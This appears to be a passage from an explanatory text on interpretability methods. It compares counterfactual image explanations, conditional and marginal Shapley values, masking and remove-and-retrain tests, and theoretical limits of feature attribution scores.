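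A change that fails to flip the copy's output still flips the original's, so this test favours explanations of what the network learned over explanations of its exact behaviour. Bender and colleagues therefore added a more practical test. They retrained the classifier with the counterfactual examples, using a simulated expert who knew which changes should matter. In the task with the tag, retraining with SCE's examples removed 69.6 per cent of the classifier's errors, compared with 37.8 per cent for ACE's and 3.0 per cent for DiME's. SCE's examples could hardly have helped so much without revealing the classifier's reliance on the tag.

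SCE is slow, because it has to work backwards through the diffusion model many times. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, present a much faster method called DiDAE. It works in five steps:

- A large, ready-made image model turns the photograph into a row of numbers.
- A dictionary supplies directions in which to move those numbers. Ideally each direction stands for one visible property, such as graffiti.
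- DiDAE moves the numbers along one direction, only as far as the range found in real images.
- A diffusion model draws the corresponding picture.
- The original classifier judges the picture. When DiDAE ranks directions by importance, a flip counts only if the intended property has also moved the right way in the new picture.

On the synthetic squares, DiDAE produced about 48 examples a second, compared with 0.02 for SCE. Retraining with DiDAE's examples removed 77 per cent of errors, compared with 91 per cent for SCE's.

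The researchers also applied DiDAE to a classifier that distinguishes freight from passenger railway cars, using a public dictionary of 6,144 directions. The direction most active in the photographs was "trains", which does not distinguish the two classes. The directions that most often flipped the classifier's output corresponded to the body of the car, graffiti, and a view along receding tracks. The tracks are a shortcut, since they are not part of the car. Retraining the classifier to ignore them removed about a fifth of its remaining errors.

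This list is short and readable, and each flip was confirmed by running the real classifier. But its entries come from a different model's dictionary and are not pixels or other input features, so a property missing from that dictionary cannot appear on the list.

### The network or the generator?

With all these methods, we can run the original network on the final picture to check that its output has flipped. The generative model influences which of the many possible flips we find and what else changes in the picture. If it has learned that most blond people in its training photographs are women, it may also make a woman's face more masculine when the search darkens her hair. The original and final pictures then differ in both hair and face, even if the classifier uses only hair. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out that it can be hard to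 tell whether a picture generated this way reflects the classifier, the generative model's representation of a normal image, or a side effect of the search.

A better generative model may not solve this. *GRAIL* (2026), which studies time-series data, reports that a more powerful generator can raise a method's measured faithfulness to the network while making that measurement less meaningful. The generator's estimates of its own uncertainty were poor on the data where the explanations scored best.

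Some researchers use methods that do not rely on an existing classifier. He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, compare images of healthy people and patients, and swap only what distinguishes the two groups, without using a classifier. They consider this an advantage because a classifier's biases cannot affect the result. That may be right for studying a disease, but someone who asks what drove a network's output wants to find those biases. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, build a classifier into the generative model itself, with a layer of concepts that people can switch on and off. This ties the image closely to the built-in classifier, not to a network that a hospital already uses.

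For an existing network, we can partly separate the two influences by undoing the changes one at a time. If we restore the woman's original face, keep the darker hair, and still get the output "not blond", the change to her face was not needed to flip the output. But the combined picture may look unlike anything in the training data, which is the problem the generative model was supposed to solve.

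## Conditioning on an input and changing it

The problem of unrealistic inputs extends to Shapley values, one of the most popular families of feature attribution scores. They go back to a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on how to divide a team's earnings among its members. We can base them on either statistical relevance or counterfactual dependence, and the two versions can give different answers about the same network.

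### The Shapley value

Suppose we learn an input's features one at a time. Our best estimate of the output starts at the network's average output and ends at the actual output. How much each feature shifts the estimate can depend on what we already know. With exclusive-or, the first feature we learn doesn't shift the estimate, and the second shifts it from 1/2 to the actual output. The *Shapley value* of a feature is its average shift over all the orders in which we could learn the features. If the exclusive-or output is 1, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/4, although neither is relevant when we test it alone.

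Let v(S) be the estimate when we know only the features in the set S. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) reviews the properties that make this formula appealing. The scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output. A feature that never changes v gets a score of zero, and two features that always change v equally get equal scores. If v is the sum of two other functions, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for those functions. No other way of dividing the total has all these properties.

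None of this fixes what v(S) is. A network usually needs a complete input, so we have to fill in the features we are pretending not to know. There are two common ways to do it:

- The *conditional version* averages the output over inputs that share the known values: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].
- The *marginal version* keeps the known values and takes the rest from randomly chosen inputs, whether or not they fit together: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

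Suppose we know only that a loan applicant earns £100,000. The conditional version fills in her savings with values from applicants who have the same income, and the marginal version uses values from all applicants. The two versions agree if the features are independent.

### A copied input

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) compares the versions on a function that takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs x₁. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both equal 1 in half of the cases. We want to explain the output for the input (1,1).

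| What we know | Conditional estimate | Marginal estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional version, whichever input we learn first raises the estimate by 1/2, and the other adds nothing, so each input gets 1/4 when we average over the two orders. In the marginal version, x₁ raises the estimate by 1/2 in either order and x₂ never changes it, so the scores are 1/2 and 0.

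The conditional score for x₂ is consistent with the rule that a feature with no effect gets zero. The rule concerns effects on v, and learning x₂ changes the conditional estimate. An input the network ignores can therefore get a nonzero score.

Janzing and colleagues think this makes the conditional version wrong for explaining an algorithm. They distinguish a person's actual features from the numbers that someone types into the program, and they consider interventions on the numbers only. The marginal estimate is what we would get on average by setting some inputs to chosen values and letting the others vary as they usually do. In Judea Pearl's notation,

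E[f(x_S, X_rest)] = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)],

where Y is the output and "do" marks an intervention. The marginal version thus belongs with the counterfactual account, and the conditional version with statistical relevance.

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, a popular software package, in 2017. They defined its scores by the conditional version, which is hard to compute, and used the marginal version as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the right quantity, and that attempts to improve the approximation made it worse.

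They also ran experiments on linear functions, including some with ten inputs, three of which had a weight of zero. They defined an input's correct contribution as its weight times its distance from its average, and the marginal scores were much closer to this than the conditional scores were. But for a linear function, the marginal version computes exactly this quantity, so a defender of conditional scores would not accept it as the standard. The experiments do show how much the two versions can differ.

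### Which combinations occur

Like *b* and *c* in the earlier data, two perfect copies of an input screen each other off. Once we know one, the other is irrelevant to the output, so no statistical test can show which one the network uses.

Now suppose the inputs disagree in 5 per cent of cases.

| x₁ | x₂ | Cases in 1,000 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 475 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 25 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 25 | 0 |
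| 0 | 0 | 475 | 0 |

If we know that x₁ = 1, the output is certain to be 1, and x₂ adds nothing. If we know only that x₂ = 1, the output is 1 with 95 per cent probability, and learning x₁ then determines it. So x₁ screens off x₂, but not the other way round. Salmon's rule now removes x₂ from the list without any intervention, in agreement with the marginal version.

The two inputs still have a correlation of 0.9, so correlation alone does not prevent us from identifying which input the network uses. With perfect copies, we cannot identify it from the data because the combinations (1,0) and (0,1) never occur. Once every combination occurs, the data include a deterministic network's output for each one, and we can calculate the marginal scores without running the network again.

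The 50 new cases hardly change the conditional Shapley values, which become 0.275 for x₁ and 0.225 for x₂. The input x₂ still gets credit because in half of the orders we learn it while x₁ is unknown. These scores measure relevance but do not drop a factor that another one screens off. If we want to know which inputs the network uses, this is a defect of the scores, but Salmon's own account does not share it.

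With large inputs, most combinations of values are missing from the data, so we usually have to experiment on the network. But we learn something new from an experiment only if it creates one of the missing combinations, and the network may never have learned to handle such an input.

### Influence through other inputs

Some people want to credit an input that the network does not use if it helps to predict one that the network does use. Kumar and colleagues mention redlining, the practice of denying loans to certain neighbourhoods, where the neighbourhood can stand in for race. Suppose a network receives both race and postcode but uses only the postcode. Race then has a marginal score of zero but a nonzero conditional score, because it helps to predict the postcode and therefore the decision.

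Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, showed how easily such an influence can disappear from the marginal scores. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and trained it further with a penalty for depending on the entry for sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5 per cent of people, but the new network's marginal score for sex, averaged over the data, was zero. The conditional scores for the two networks were similar.

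A score of zero is correct if the question is whether changing the entry for sex would change the output, but it would mislead an auditor who took it to mean that the network treats men and women alike. A positive conditional score shows that the output is associated with sex, but not how the association arises. The network might infer a person's sex from other entries, or it might use only working hours, which would also produce a positive score if men worked longer hours.

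Conditioning on an input can also tell us more about the data than about the network. Frye and colleagues proved that if a model's predictions match the true probabilities, its conditional scores depend only on how well each input predicts the true label. They checked this on a random forest (a collection of decision trees) that uses the answers to ten yes-or-no questions about drug use to predict whether someone has taken LSD. They trained 1,024 further models, one for each subset of the ten answers, and measured how much accuracy each answer added on average. These gains agreed with the original model's conditional scores. Any other model that predicted equally well would have got the same scores, however it used its inputs.

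### Inputs unlike the data

The marginal version has its own problem, because it feeds the network off-distribution inputs. Kumar and colleagues imagine a network with three inputs, the last of which is always the product of the other two. If we hold the first two at 2 and 3 and draw the last from the data, we might give the network (2, 3, −1). No input in training broke the product rule, so training didn't determine how the network should respond to one that does. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the example of a person under 16 with a driving licence.

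Frye and colleagues tested how much harm this can do in a case where they knew the right answer. Each of their 10,000 data points had 20 features, which were noisy readings of a single hidden value, either 0 or 1. One per cent of the points were outliers, whose first five features clustered around the opposite value instead. A tree-based detector identified every outlier. A good explanation of an outlier should give those five features the five highest scores. The marginal scores failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers at low noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional scores failed far less often.

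If we replace some features of a point near 0 with those of a point near 1, we get the kind of mixture that the detector is designed to flag. The marginal scores therefore partly reflect outliers that the method created.

People can also exploit this weakness. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate when given realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial mixtures that SHAP produces. The resulting explanations made the models look fair.

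Rozenfeld regards such troubles as practical ones, caused by sparse data or by networks that extrapolate badly, and thinks we can often remedy them at least in part. That seems right for rare combinations, since we could collect more of them, but it is less convincing for impossible ones. There are no licensed ten-year-olds to add to the training set, and no fact about them that would make one output better than another. The network does respond to such an input, as it does to an adversarial example, but it is doubtful whether that response bears on why an ordinary applicant got her result.

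### Removing pixels

For images, many methods fill in the missing features more crudely, by painting over part of the picture. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, examined how this affects ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They blacked out small square patches of photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with a thousand classes. Once a quarter of the picture was black, most of the classifier's answers had little to do with what remained visible. With half of each picture black, its answers were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because it was classifying the pattern of black squares.

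This also made the explanations unreliable. LIME, the linear-formula method, scores regions of an image by removing them. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different colours filling the removed regions, and for ResNet-50 the resulting lists agreed with each other little more than random lists would. Removing the regions that LIME ranked highest also changed the classifier's answers no faster than removing random regions.

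They got much better results with a vision transformer, a network that treats an image as a set of patches. It can run on only some of the patches, so the others can be left out instead of painted over. Its output mostly stayed the same even when large parts of the image were removed, and its LIME explanations were clearly better than random ones.

The same bias appears in medicine. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a network correctly classifies as "tumor". Masking regions away from the tumour changed the output to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Those regions pass the but-for test, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude that they contained evidence of a tumour.

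Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias by adding one simple layer after the network's output, trained so that the result for a masked input matches the network's result for the original. This takes little computation and often reduced the bias more than retraining the whole network did. However, the scores then describe the network together with the added layer, and that layer is based on a rule that masking should normally not change the output.

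Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, used the more computationally intensive method of retraining. They replaced a randomly chosen 90 per cent of the pixels in each ImageNet picture with the average colour.

| Pictures | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Trained on unaltered pictures | 76.68% |
| 90% of pixels removed | Trained on unaltered pictures | 0.5% |
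| 90% of pixels removed | Trained on such pictures | 63.53% |

The last two rows differ by 63 percentage points, although the same amount of each picture is missing. The 0.5 per cent is the effect of an intervention on the original network and is barely better than guessing. The 63.53 per cent reflects how much information about the right answer the remaining pixels carry. So the original network must have collapsed mostly because the pictures were strange, and only a little because information was lost.

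Hooker and colleagues turned this into a test of attribution methods called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They remove from every picture the pixels that a method ranks highest, train a new network on the altered pictures, and measure how far its accuracy falls. Three common methods based on gradients did no better than a random ranking. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, two variants that combine many noisy estimates, clearly did better than random.

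These results are less damaging than they look, because the test can fail when one input copies another. Suppose a network uses x₁ and ignores its copy x₂. A correct method ranks x₁ highest, but when we remove x₁ and retrain, the new network learns to use x₂ instead. Accuracy stays the same, and the correct method appears worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is gone, so they remove pixels in several steps. But the test still measures information about the true label, using a different network from the one we wanted to explain.

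Later work found further faults in ROAR. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, often improved the ROAR scores of attribution maps by processing the maps in ways that could not add information about the network. The test tends to favour blurry maps. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, point out that ROAR removes the features with the highest attribution scores first. Features with negative scores, which count against the network's answer, therefore stay in place, and a retrained network can learn from them.

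Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the top-ranked features, removing the others, and checking how well a network can still perform. They also suggest retraining only the last layer, which with their settings is about a hundred times faster than full retraining. Because the earlier layers remain unchanged, the result reflects the original network more closely.

### Attempts to settle the choice

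*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that marginal scores are true to the model and conditional scores are true to the data, so the right choice depends on the purpose. Rozenfeld rejects this view and argues that the conditional version is unsound. He shows that, for two features, it is equivalent to averaging the scores from two causal assumptions. In one, x₁ causes x₂ and gets all the credit for what they share. In the other, x₂ causes x₁ and gets that credit. For the copied input, these assumptions give scores of (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2), which average to the conditional result of (1/4, 1/4). The assumptions may both be false, since the inputs might have a common cause.

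This is a strong objection to reading conditional scores as causes, but not to using them to measure how much learning a feature improves a guess about the output. The marginal version is better for identifying which inputs drove the output, because it never credits an input that the network ignores. However, its scores can be trusted only to the extent that the mixtures it creates resemble real inputs.

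*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) instead favors conditioning for programs that learn by trial and error. Mixing features from different situations may produce a situation that cannot exist, and asking what the program would do there makes little sense. The paper adds that trained models tend to use every input at least slightly, so it matters less that changing inputs gives ignored ones a score of zero. This second argument is weaker than the first, because conditional scores can still give a large share to an input that has almost no effect.

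Another option is to report where the credit comes from. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) divides the conditional score into a part due to the model and a part due to dependence between features. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar split into direct and indirect effects. Under its formula, the 1/4 that x₁ gets in the conditional version is all direct and the 1/4 that x₂ gets is all indirect, which shows that the network does not use x₂.

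Heskes and colleagues' main proposal is to let an intervention on one feature affect the others as it would in the real world. Suppose a network receives the temperature and the season but uses only the temperature to predict bicycle rentals, adding 100 rentals for each degree. The average temperature is 12 degrees over the year, 4 in winter and 14 in autumn. On a day of 13 degrees, the prediction is 100 above its yearly average in either season.

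| Day at 13 degrees | Marginal: season | Marginal: temperature | Causal: season | Causal: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0 | +100 | −400 | +500 |
| Autumn | 0 | +100 | +100 | 0 |

The causal scores reflect that 13 degrees is warm for winter and slightly cool for autumn. Heskes and colleagues think this is closer to how people explain things, and they may be right. But the network does the same calculation on both days, so the difference between the rows comes from the climate, not the network.

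Such scores also require causal knowledge that may not be available from the data. Suppose a network predicts hours of sleep from sleep apnoea and ignores obesity. Obesity gets some of the credit if it contributes to apnoea, but none if a genetic predisposition causes both instead. *Causal SHAP* (2025) uses a discovery algorithm to try to learn the causal relations from the data, but data alone are not always enough to distinguish such cases.

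Recent proposals address different causal questions. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) credits each feature only with the effect it adds to what it inherits from other features, just as a relay runner who receives the baton late is responsible only for any further delay. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assigns scores to the arrows of a causal diagram, so a feature can get credit for both its direct effect on the output and its effect through other features. Both methods need a diagram of how the features influence one another.

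*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) is about the world outside the network. In its example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Diabetes and carbohydrates both raise blood glucose, so a high reading is weaker evidence of diabetes if the patient has eaten a lot. Ordinary conditional scores therefore make a large breakfast appear to lower the risk of diabetes. Martin and Haufe's method intervenes on the glucose level instead of conditioning on it, and gives breakfast a score of zero. That score is correct for the disease, but breakfast still helps drive a good network's output, as age does in the earlier blood-pressure example.

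Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they ask researchers to state how they fill in absent features. Stating this would help, because the choice is easy to overlook and the most readable scores are not necessarily the soundest. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes an audit in which analysts rated one variant of the marginal version the clearest. This variant draws each missing feature separately, which breaks even the links among the missing features and makes the network's inputs less realistic.

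## How the two lists compare on the same prediction

The small classifier outputs 1 if 0.4*a* + 0.1*b* + 0.1*c* ≥ 0.5. The table gives three lists for its output on (1,1,1), assuming all eight inputs are equally likely.

| Kind of list | Result |
|---|---|
| Minimal sets of features whose joint change flips the output | {*a*} and {*b*, *c*} |
| Minimal sets of features that fix the output whatever the others do | {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*} |
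| Shapley values | 11/24 for *a*, 1/12 for *b*, 1/12 for *c* |

The sets in the first row, which we can call minimal flipping sets, are but-for causes, so they belong to the counterfactual account. The second row contains the minimal sufficient sets, which we find by searching for a few features that make the rest statistically irrelevant. The Shapley values could come from either account, because the conditional and marginal versions agree when the features are independent.

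To calculate the Shapley values, we start with the average output, 3/8, as our estimate. Learning that *a* = 1 raises the estimate by 3/8 if we learn it first, which happens in a third of the orders, and by 1/2 otherwise. Its Shapley value is the average over all orders, 11/24. Learning that *b* = 1 raises the estimate by 1/8 if we learn it first and by 1/4 if we learn it second, after *a*. It adds nothing in the other orders, so its Shapley value is 1/12.

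All three lists include every feature and favour *a*. Both kinds of set also show that *b* and *c* can substitute for each other, which the scores do not show.

### One kind of set determines the other

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) that each row of sets determines the other. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every flipping set, and the same holds with the two kinds swapped. For example, {*a*, *b*} shares *a* with {*a*} and *b* with {*b*, *c*}. If we dropped either feature, it would no longer overlap with one of those sets.

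They derived this from a theorem that Reiter used in the 1980s to diagnose faulty systems, but the main idea takes only two steps:

- Suppose a sufficient set shares no feature with some flipping set. We could then flip the output by changing the flipping set while every feature in the sufficient set kept its value. That contradicts the definition of a sufficient set.
- Suppose a set S shares a feature with every flipping set. The features outside S then do not contain a flipping set, so no change to them can flip the output. S is therefore sufficient.

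It follows, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states, that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal flipping set. It also follows that a feature that can flip the output alone, like *a*, belongs to every sufficient set. If one person receives the flipping set {*b*, *c*} and another receives the sufficient set {*a*, *b*}, their lists are compatible because they are answers to different questions about the same classifier. Each person would need the complete collection of sets to work out the other's answer.

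The result covers whether the output changes, but not which output it changes to. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the sets of inputs that fix the output at 7 correspond to the sets that can turn it into something other than 7. We can't use this correspondence to find which changes would turn it into a 9. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) extends the correspondence to sets that fix the output only with a chosen probability.

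### When every combination can occur

A similar agreement holds for single features if every combination of values has some chance of occurring. In that case, the earlier test counts a feature as relevant given all the others exactly when changing that feature alone changes the output for at least one input. In a deterministic network, the probability of an output is 0 or 1 once we know the complete input. If we know everything except one feature, the probability is an average of these zeros and ones over the values that feature could take, weighted by how likely each value is given the other features. Every value has some weight, so learning the missing feature never changes the probability only if changing the feature never changes the output.

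The exact probabilities do not matter here as long as none is zero. When some combinations of inputs never occur, as when one input is a perfect copy of another, changing an input can change the output even though that input is not statistically relevant given the others.

A feature that changes the output in some cases might not change it in the case we want to explain. The two accounts can disagree about a single case because a but-for test keeps the other features at their actual values, while a probability such as P(Y | *a* = 1) averages over their possible values, most of which belong to other cases.

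The small classifier's output of 0 on (1,0,0) shows the difference. Changing *b* alone or *c* alone flips this output, so the minimal flipping sets are {*b*} and {*c*}, and the only minimal sufficient set is {*b*, *c*}. The probability of a 0 is 5/8 before we learn any feature's value.

| Feature value | Probability of 0 once we know it | In a minimal set of either kind? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
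| *a* = 1 | 1/4 | No | +5/24 |
| *b* = 0 | 3/4 | Yes | −7/24 |
| *c* = 0 | 3/4 | Yes | −7/24 |

A positive Shapley value here means that the feature moves the estimate towards an output of 1. As before, *a* = 1 is relevant to this output on Salmon's account but not a cause of it on the counterfactual account. We know everything about this classifier, so better measurement would not remove the disagreement.

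### What LIME and SHAP have to do with Salmon

Most experiments do not compare the two accounts themselves. They compare counterfactual examples with LIME and SHAP, which only approximate a statistical relevance account.

LIME fits its linear formula to the network's outputs for random variations of an input. Mothilal and Tan point out that, with yes-or-no features, each coefficient estimates the probability of the output given the feature's present value minus its probability given the other value. If LIME gave all eight inputs of the small classifier equal weight, the coefficients would be 3/4 for *a* and 1/4 each for *b* and *c*. These coefficients measure relevance, but the reference class consists of artificial variations instead of real cases. The linear formula also ignores interactions between features.

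SHAP usually calculates the marginal Shapley value, so it is partly interventional. Neither tool applies Salmon's screening-off rule.

SHAP's results also contain estimation errors. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, ran SHAP on classifiers simple enough for Shapley values to be calculated exactly. SHAP's ranking of the features almost never matched the exact ranking. So when SHAP disagrees with a counterfactual method, the cause may be estimation error rather than a flaw in the idea behind SHAP.

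### Experiments on loans, incomes and hospital admissions

Mothilal and Tan compared LIME and SHAP with counterfactual examples from DiCE and from the method of Wachter and colleagues. Three of their datasets concern income or credit: Adult-Income and LendingClub, which have eight features each, and German-Credit, which has 20. They used 200 test inputs from each dataset and measured two properties of the features that LIME or SHAP ranked first, second and third:

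- *Necessity* is the share of the requested counterfactual examples that a search can find by changing only that feature.
- *Sufficiency* is how much the share of examples found falls when that feature must keep its value and all the others may change.

On German-Credit, none of the three top features had a necessity above 50 per cent, and it was often below 30 per cent. The features outside the top three, which the search could change together, reached a necessity of almost 100 per cent. Sufficiency was near zero on Adult-Income and German-Credit. LendingClub was different because one feature, the grade that the lending company gives each loan, dominates it. LIME ranked this grade first for 98 per cent of the inputs and SHAP for 73 per cent. Changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to find one counterfactual example, but the grade's sufficiency with DiCE was below 20 per cent.

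Mothilal and Tan conclude that highly ranked features are often neither necessary nor sufficient. This is true under their definitions, which are demanding. On German-Credit, the comparison is between one feature and 17. The necessity measure also counts only distinct examples, and the researchers asked for up to eight per input. The loan grade has seven levels, so changing it alone can produce at most six distinct examples, and its necessity cannot exceed 75 per cent when eight are required.

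The sufficiency measure has a similar problem. If we hold *a* at 1 in the small classifier, we can still flip the output for (1,1,1) by changing *b* and *c*. So *a* has a sufficiency of zero, although learning that *a* = 1 doubles the probability that the output is 1, from 3/8 to 3/4. A search tests only whether any flip remains possible, not how often the output would stay the same. When a network has many features, we should expect almost any single feature to fail this test.

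The order of the features is more informative than the percentages. Features that LIME and SHAP ranked higher generally had higher necessity. The one exception was LIME's second-ranked feature on Adult-Income, which was usually education. So the rankings gave some information about what would flip an output.

Mothilal and Tan also ranked features by how often the counterfactual examples changed them. On German-Credit, DiCE's top two features for 98 per cent of the inputs were the number of credits a person already had at the bank and the number of people they had to support. LIME ranked these only 13th and 18th on average. The correlation between DiCE's average scores and those of LIME or SHAP was below 0.25 on this dataset and sometimes negative.

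The results don't split cleanly between the two accounts, because the choice of counterfactual method can matter as much as the choice to use one. The scores from Wachter and colleagues' method agreed less with DiCE's than with those of LIME and SHAP. DiCE rewards variety among its counterfactuals, which can lead it to change features that other methods score as unimportant.

The network trained on the fourth dataset is closer to the ones people want to explain. It had two hidden layers and used 222 features to predict whether emergency patients would be admitted to hospital. Of these features, 200 recorded whether the patient had a particular complaint, nine were demographic, and 13 came from triage, the first assessment of how urgent a case is. LIME and SHAP had agreed well on the small datasets, but their average scores here were almost uncorrelated. SHAP scored most of the complaints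 close to zero, while LIME's scores for them varied widely.

An auditor who used only LIME might decide that demographic features such as race and gender hardly mattered, because LIME ranked them low. DiCE and SHAP both ranked them higher. Mothilal and Tan note that such features can be legitimate medical signals, so a high rank does not prove discrimination, but it would give the auditor a reason to look further.

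LIME's ranking also did not match the counterfactual results on this dataset. Changing its third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactual examples as changing its first or second. In about 26 per cent of the cases, this third feature was the severity level the triage nurse had assigned, an obvious input for the network to use.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the overlap more directly by comparing SHAP's scores with minimal flipping sets. Their classifier, a collection of decision trees, distinguished real handwritten digits from fakes generated by a neural network. For each of 100 images, they collected the pixels in the 100 smallest flipping sets, which came to about 60 pixels on average. They then took the same number of pixels from the top of SHAP's ranking. The two selections shared 40 per cent of their pixels. Two random selections of 60 out of 784 pixels would share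 about 8 per cent, so the overlap was much higher than chance, but SHAP's selection still left out most of the pixels in the flipping sets.

The flipping sets also helped explain SHAP's scores. SHAP had highlighted some pixels at the edge of the image, which seemed odd, but many of these flipped the output on their own. The network that made the fakes sometimes left grey pixels there, and the classifier had learned to detect them.

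### Between sufficient and necessary

Sufficient sets and flipping sets have a sharp boundary, because a set either fixes the output or doesn't. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) replaces this boundary with a matter of degree. With v(S) as the average output when we know only the features in S, as for Shapley values, a set S is

- *sufficient* to the extent that v(S) is close to the actual output;
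- *necessary* to the extent that the average output without S is close to v(∅), the average when we keep no features at all.

This kind of necessity differs from being a but-for cause. For the small classifier at (1,1,1), v(∅) is 3/8. Removing *a* and keeping *b* and *c* gives an average of 1/2, so {*a*} misses full necessity by 1/8. Removing *b* and *c* and keeping *a* gives an average of 3/4, so {*b*, *c*} misses it by 3/8. Yet changing *b* and *c* together flips the output, as changing *a* does. The two notions differ because removing features means averaging over their possible values, while a flip needs only one suitable set of values.

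The paper then looks for a small set with the lowest value of

α × (distance from sufficiency) + (1 − α) × (distance from necessity),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that we choose. With α = 1/2 and a limit of two features, the best sets for (1,1,1) are {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*}. Both are fully sufficient and miss necessity by 1/8.

Here too, a nearly sufficient set and a nearly necessary set must share at least one feature, provided that the first stays nearly sufficient when we add features and that the actual output is far enough from v(∅). If they shared none, removing the nearly necessary set would leave the nearly sufficient set in place. The average output would then have to be close to both the actual output and v(∅), which are too far apart for that.

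In experiments on a network that detects bleeding in brain scans, the sufficient sets marked one or two areas of bleeding but never all of them, since one area was enough for the network to detect bleeding. The necessary sets included at least part of every area. Someone who saw only the sufficient set might wrongly conclude that the network had overlooked the other areas.

In one of these scans, removing the necessary set lowered the output to about 0.64, the network's output for an average image. If the cutoff for reporting a bleed were 0.5, the network would still have reported one. A set that is necessary in this sense may therefore fail the but-for test.

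A second network classified celebrity photographs by whether the person was smiling. The sufficient set contained only the mouth. When the researchers kept the rest of the face and generated a new mouth, the new faces still smiled, because the eyes and dimples indicated a smile. The necessary set included the eyes and dimples as well as the mouth, and when the researchers regenerated the whole set, about half of the new faces had no smile.

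The paper also tested existing attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. Many found sufficient sets in both experiments, but none reliably found small necessary ones. This fits Mothilal and Tan's view that attribution methods lean towards sufficiency and counterfactual methods towards necessity.

### Why a score may not predict the effect of a change

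Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some attribution scores cannot reliably tell us how a network would respond to a change in a feature. Their theorems cover every method with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over some baseline, which may be the training data or a single reference input.
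- *Linearity*: if the network just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score is the one it would get if its own function were the whole network.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Suppose a loan network uses only income. By completeness, the score for an applicant's income is the network's output for her minus the average output for the baseline population. Suppose her output is 0.5 and would rise if she earned slightly more. If the average is 0.2, the score is +0.3. If we change the network's behaviour only for people with very different incomes, so that the average becomes 0.8, the score becomes −0.3, even though her output is still 0.5 and would still rise if she earned slightly more.

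Two networks can give this applicant the same output and have the same average, so income gets the same score in both. Yet a small rise in her income may improve her result in one network and worsen it in the other. We cannot tell from the score alone which network we have.

Bilodeau and colleagues generalised this idea. For any behaviour of a network near the input and any score, they proved that there is a network with that behaviour and that score. It follows that no rule for reading the scores can do better than guessing in the worst case. More precisely, suppose we use a score to decide whether a network depends on a feature near the input. Let the sensitivity be the lowest chance of detecting a real dependence in any such network, and the specificity the lowest chance of correctly reporting that there is none. Then

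specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than a coin toss that ignores the network.

The proof assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes we are interested in, since otherwise we could not alter the average without altering the local behaviour. It also assumes that the class of possible networks is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Moderately sized ReLU networks meet this second condition. The theorem is for continuous features, though Bilodeau and colleagues think it extends to discrete features with more than a few values. It does not apply to the small classifier, whose features have only two values.

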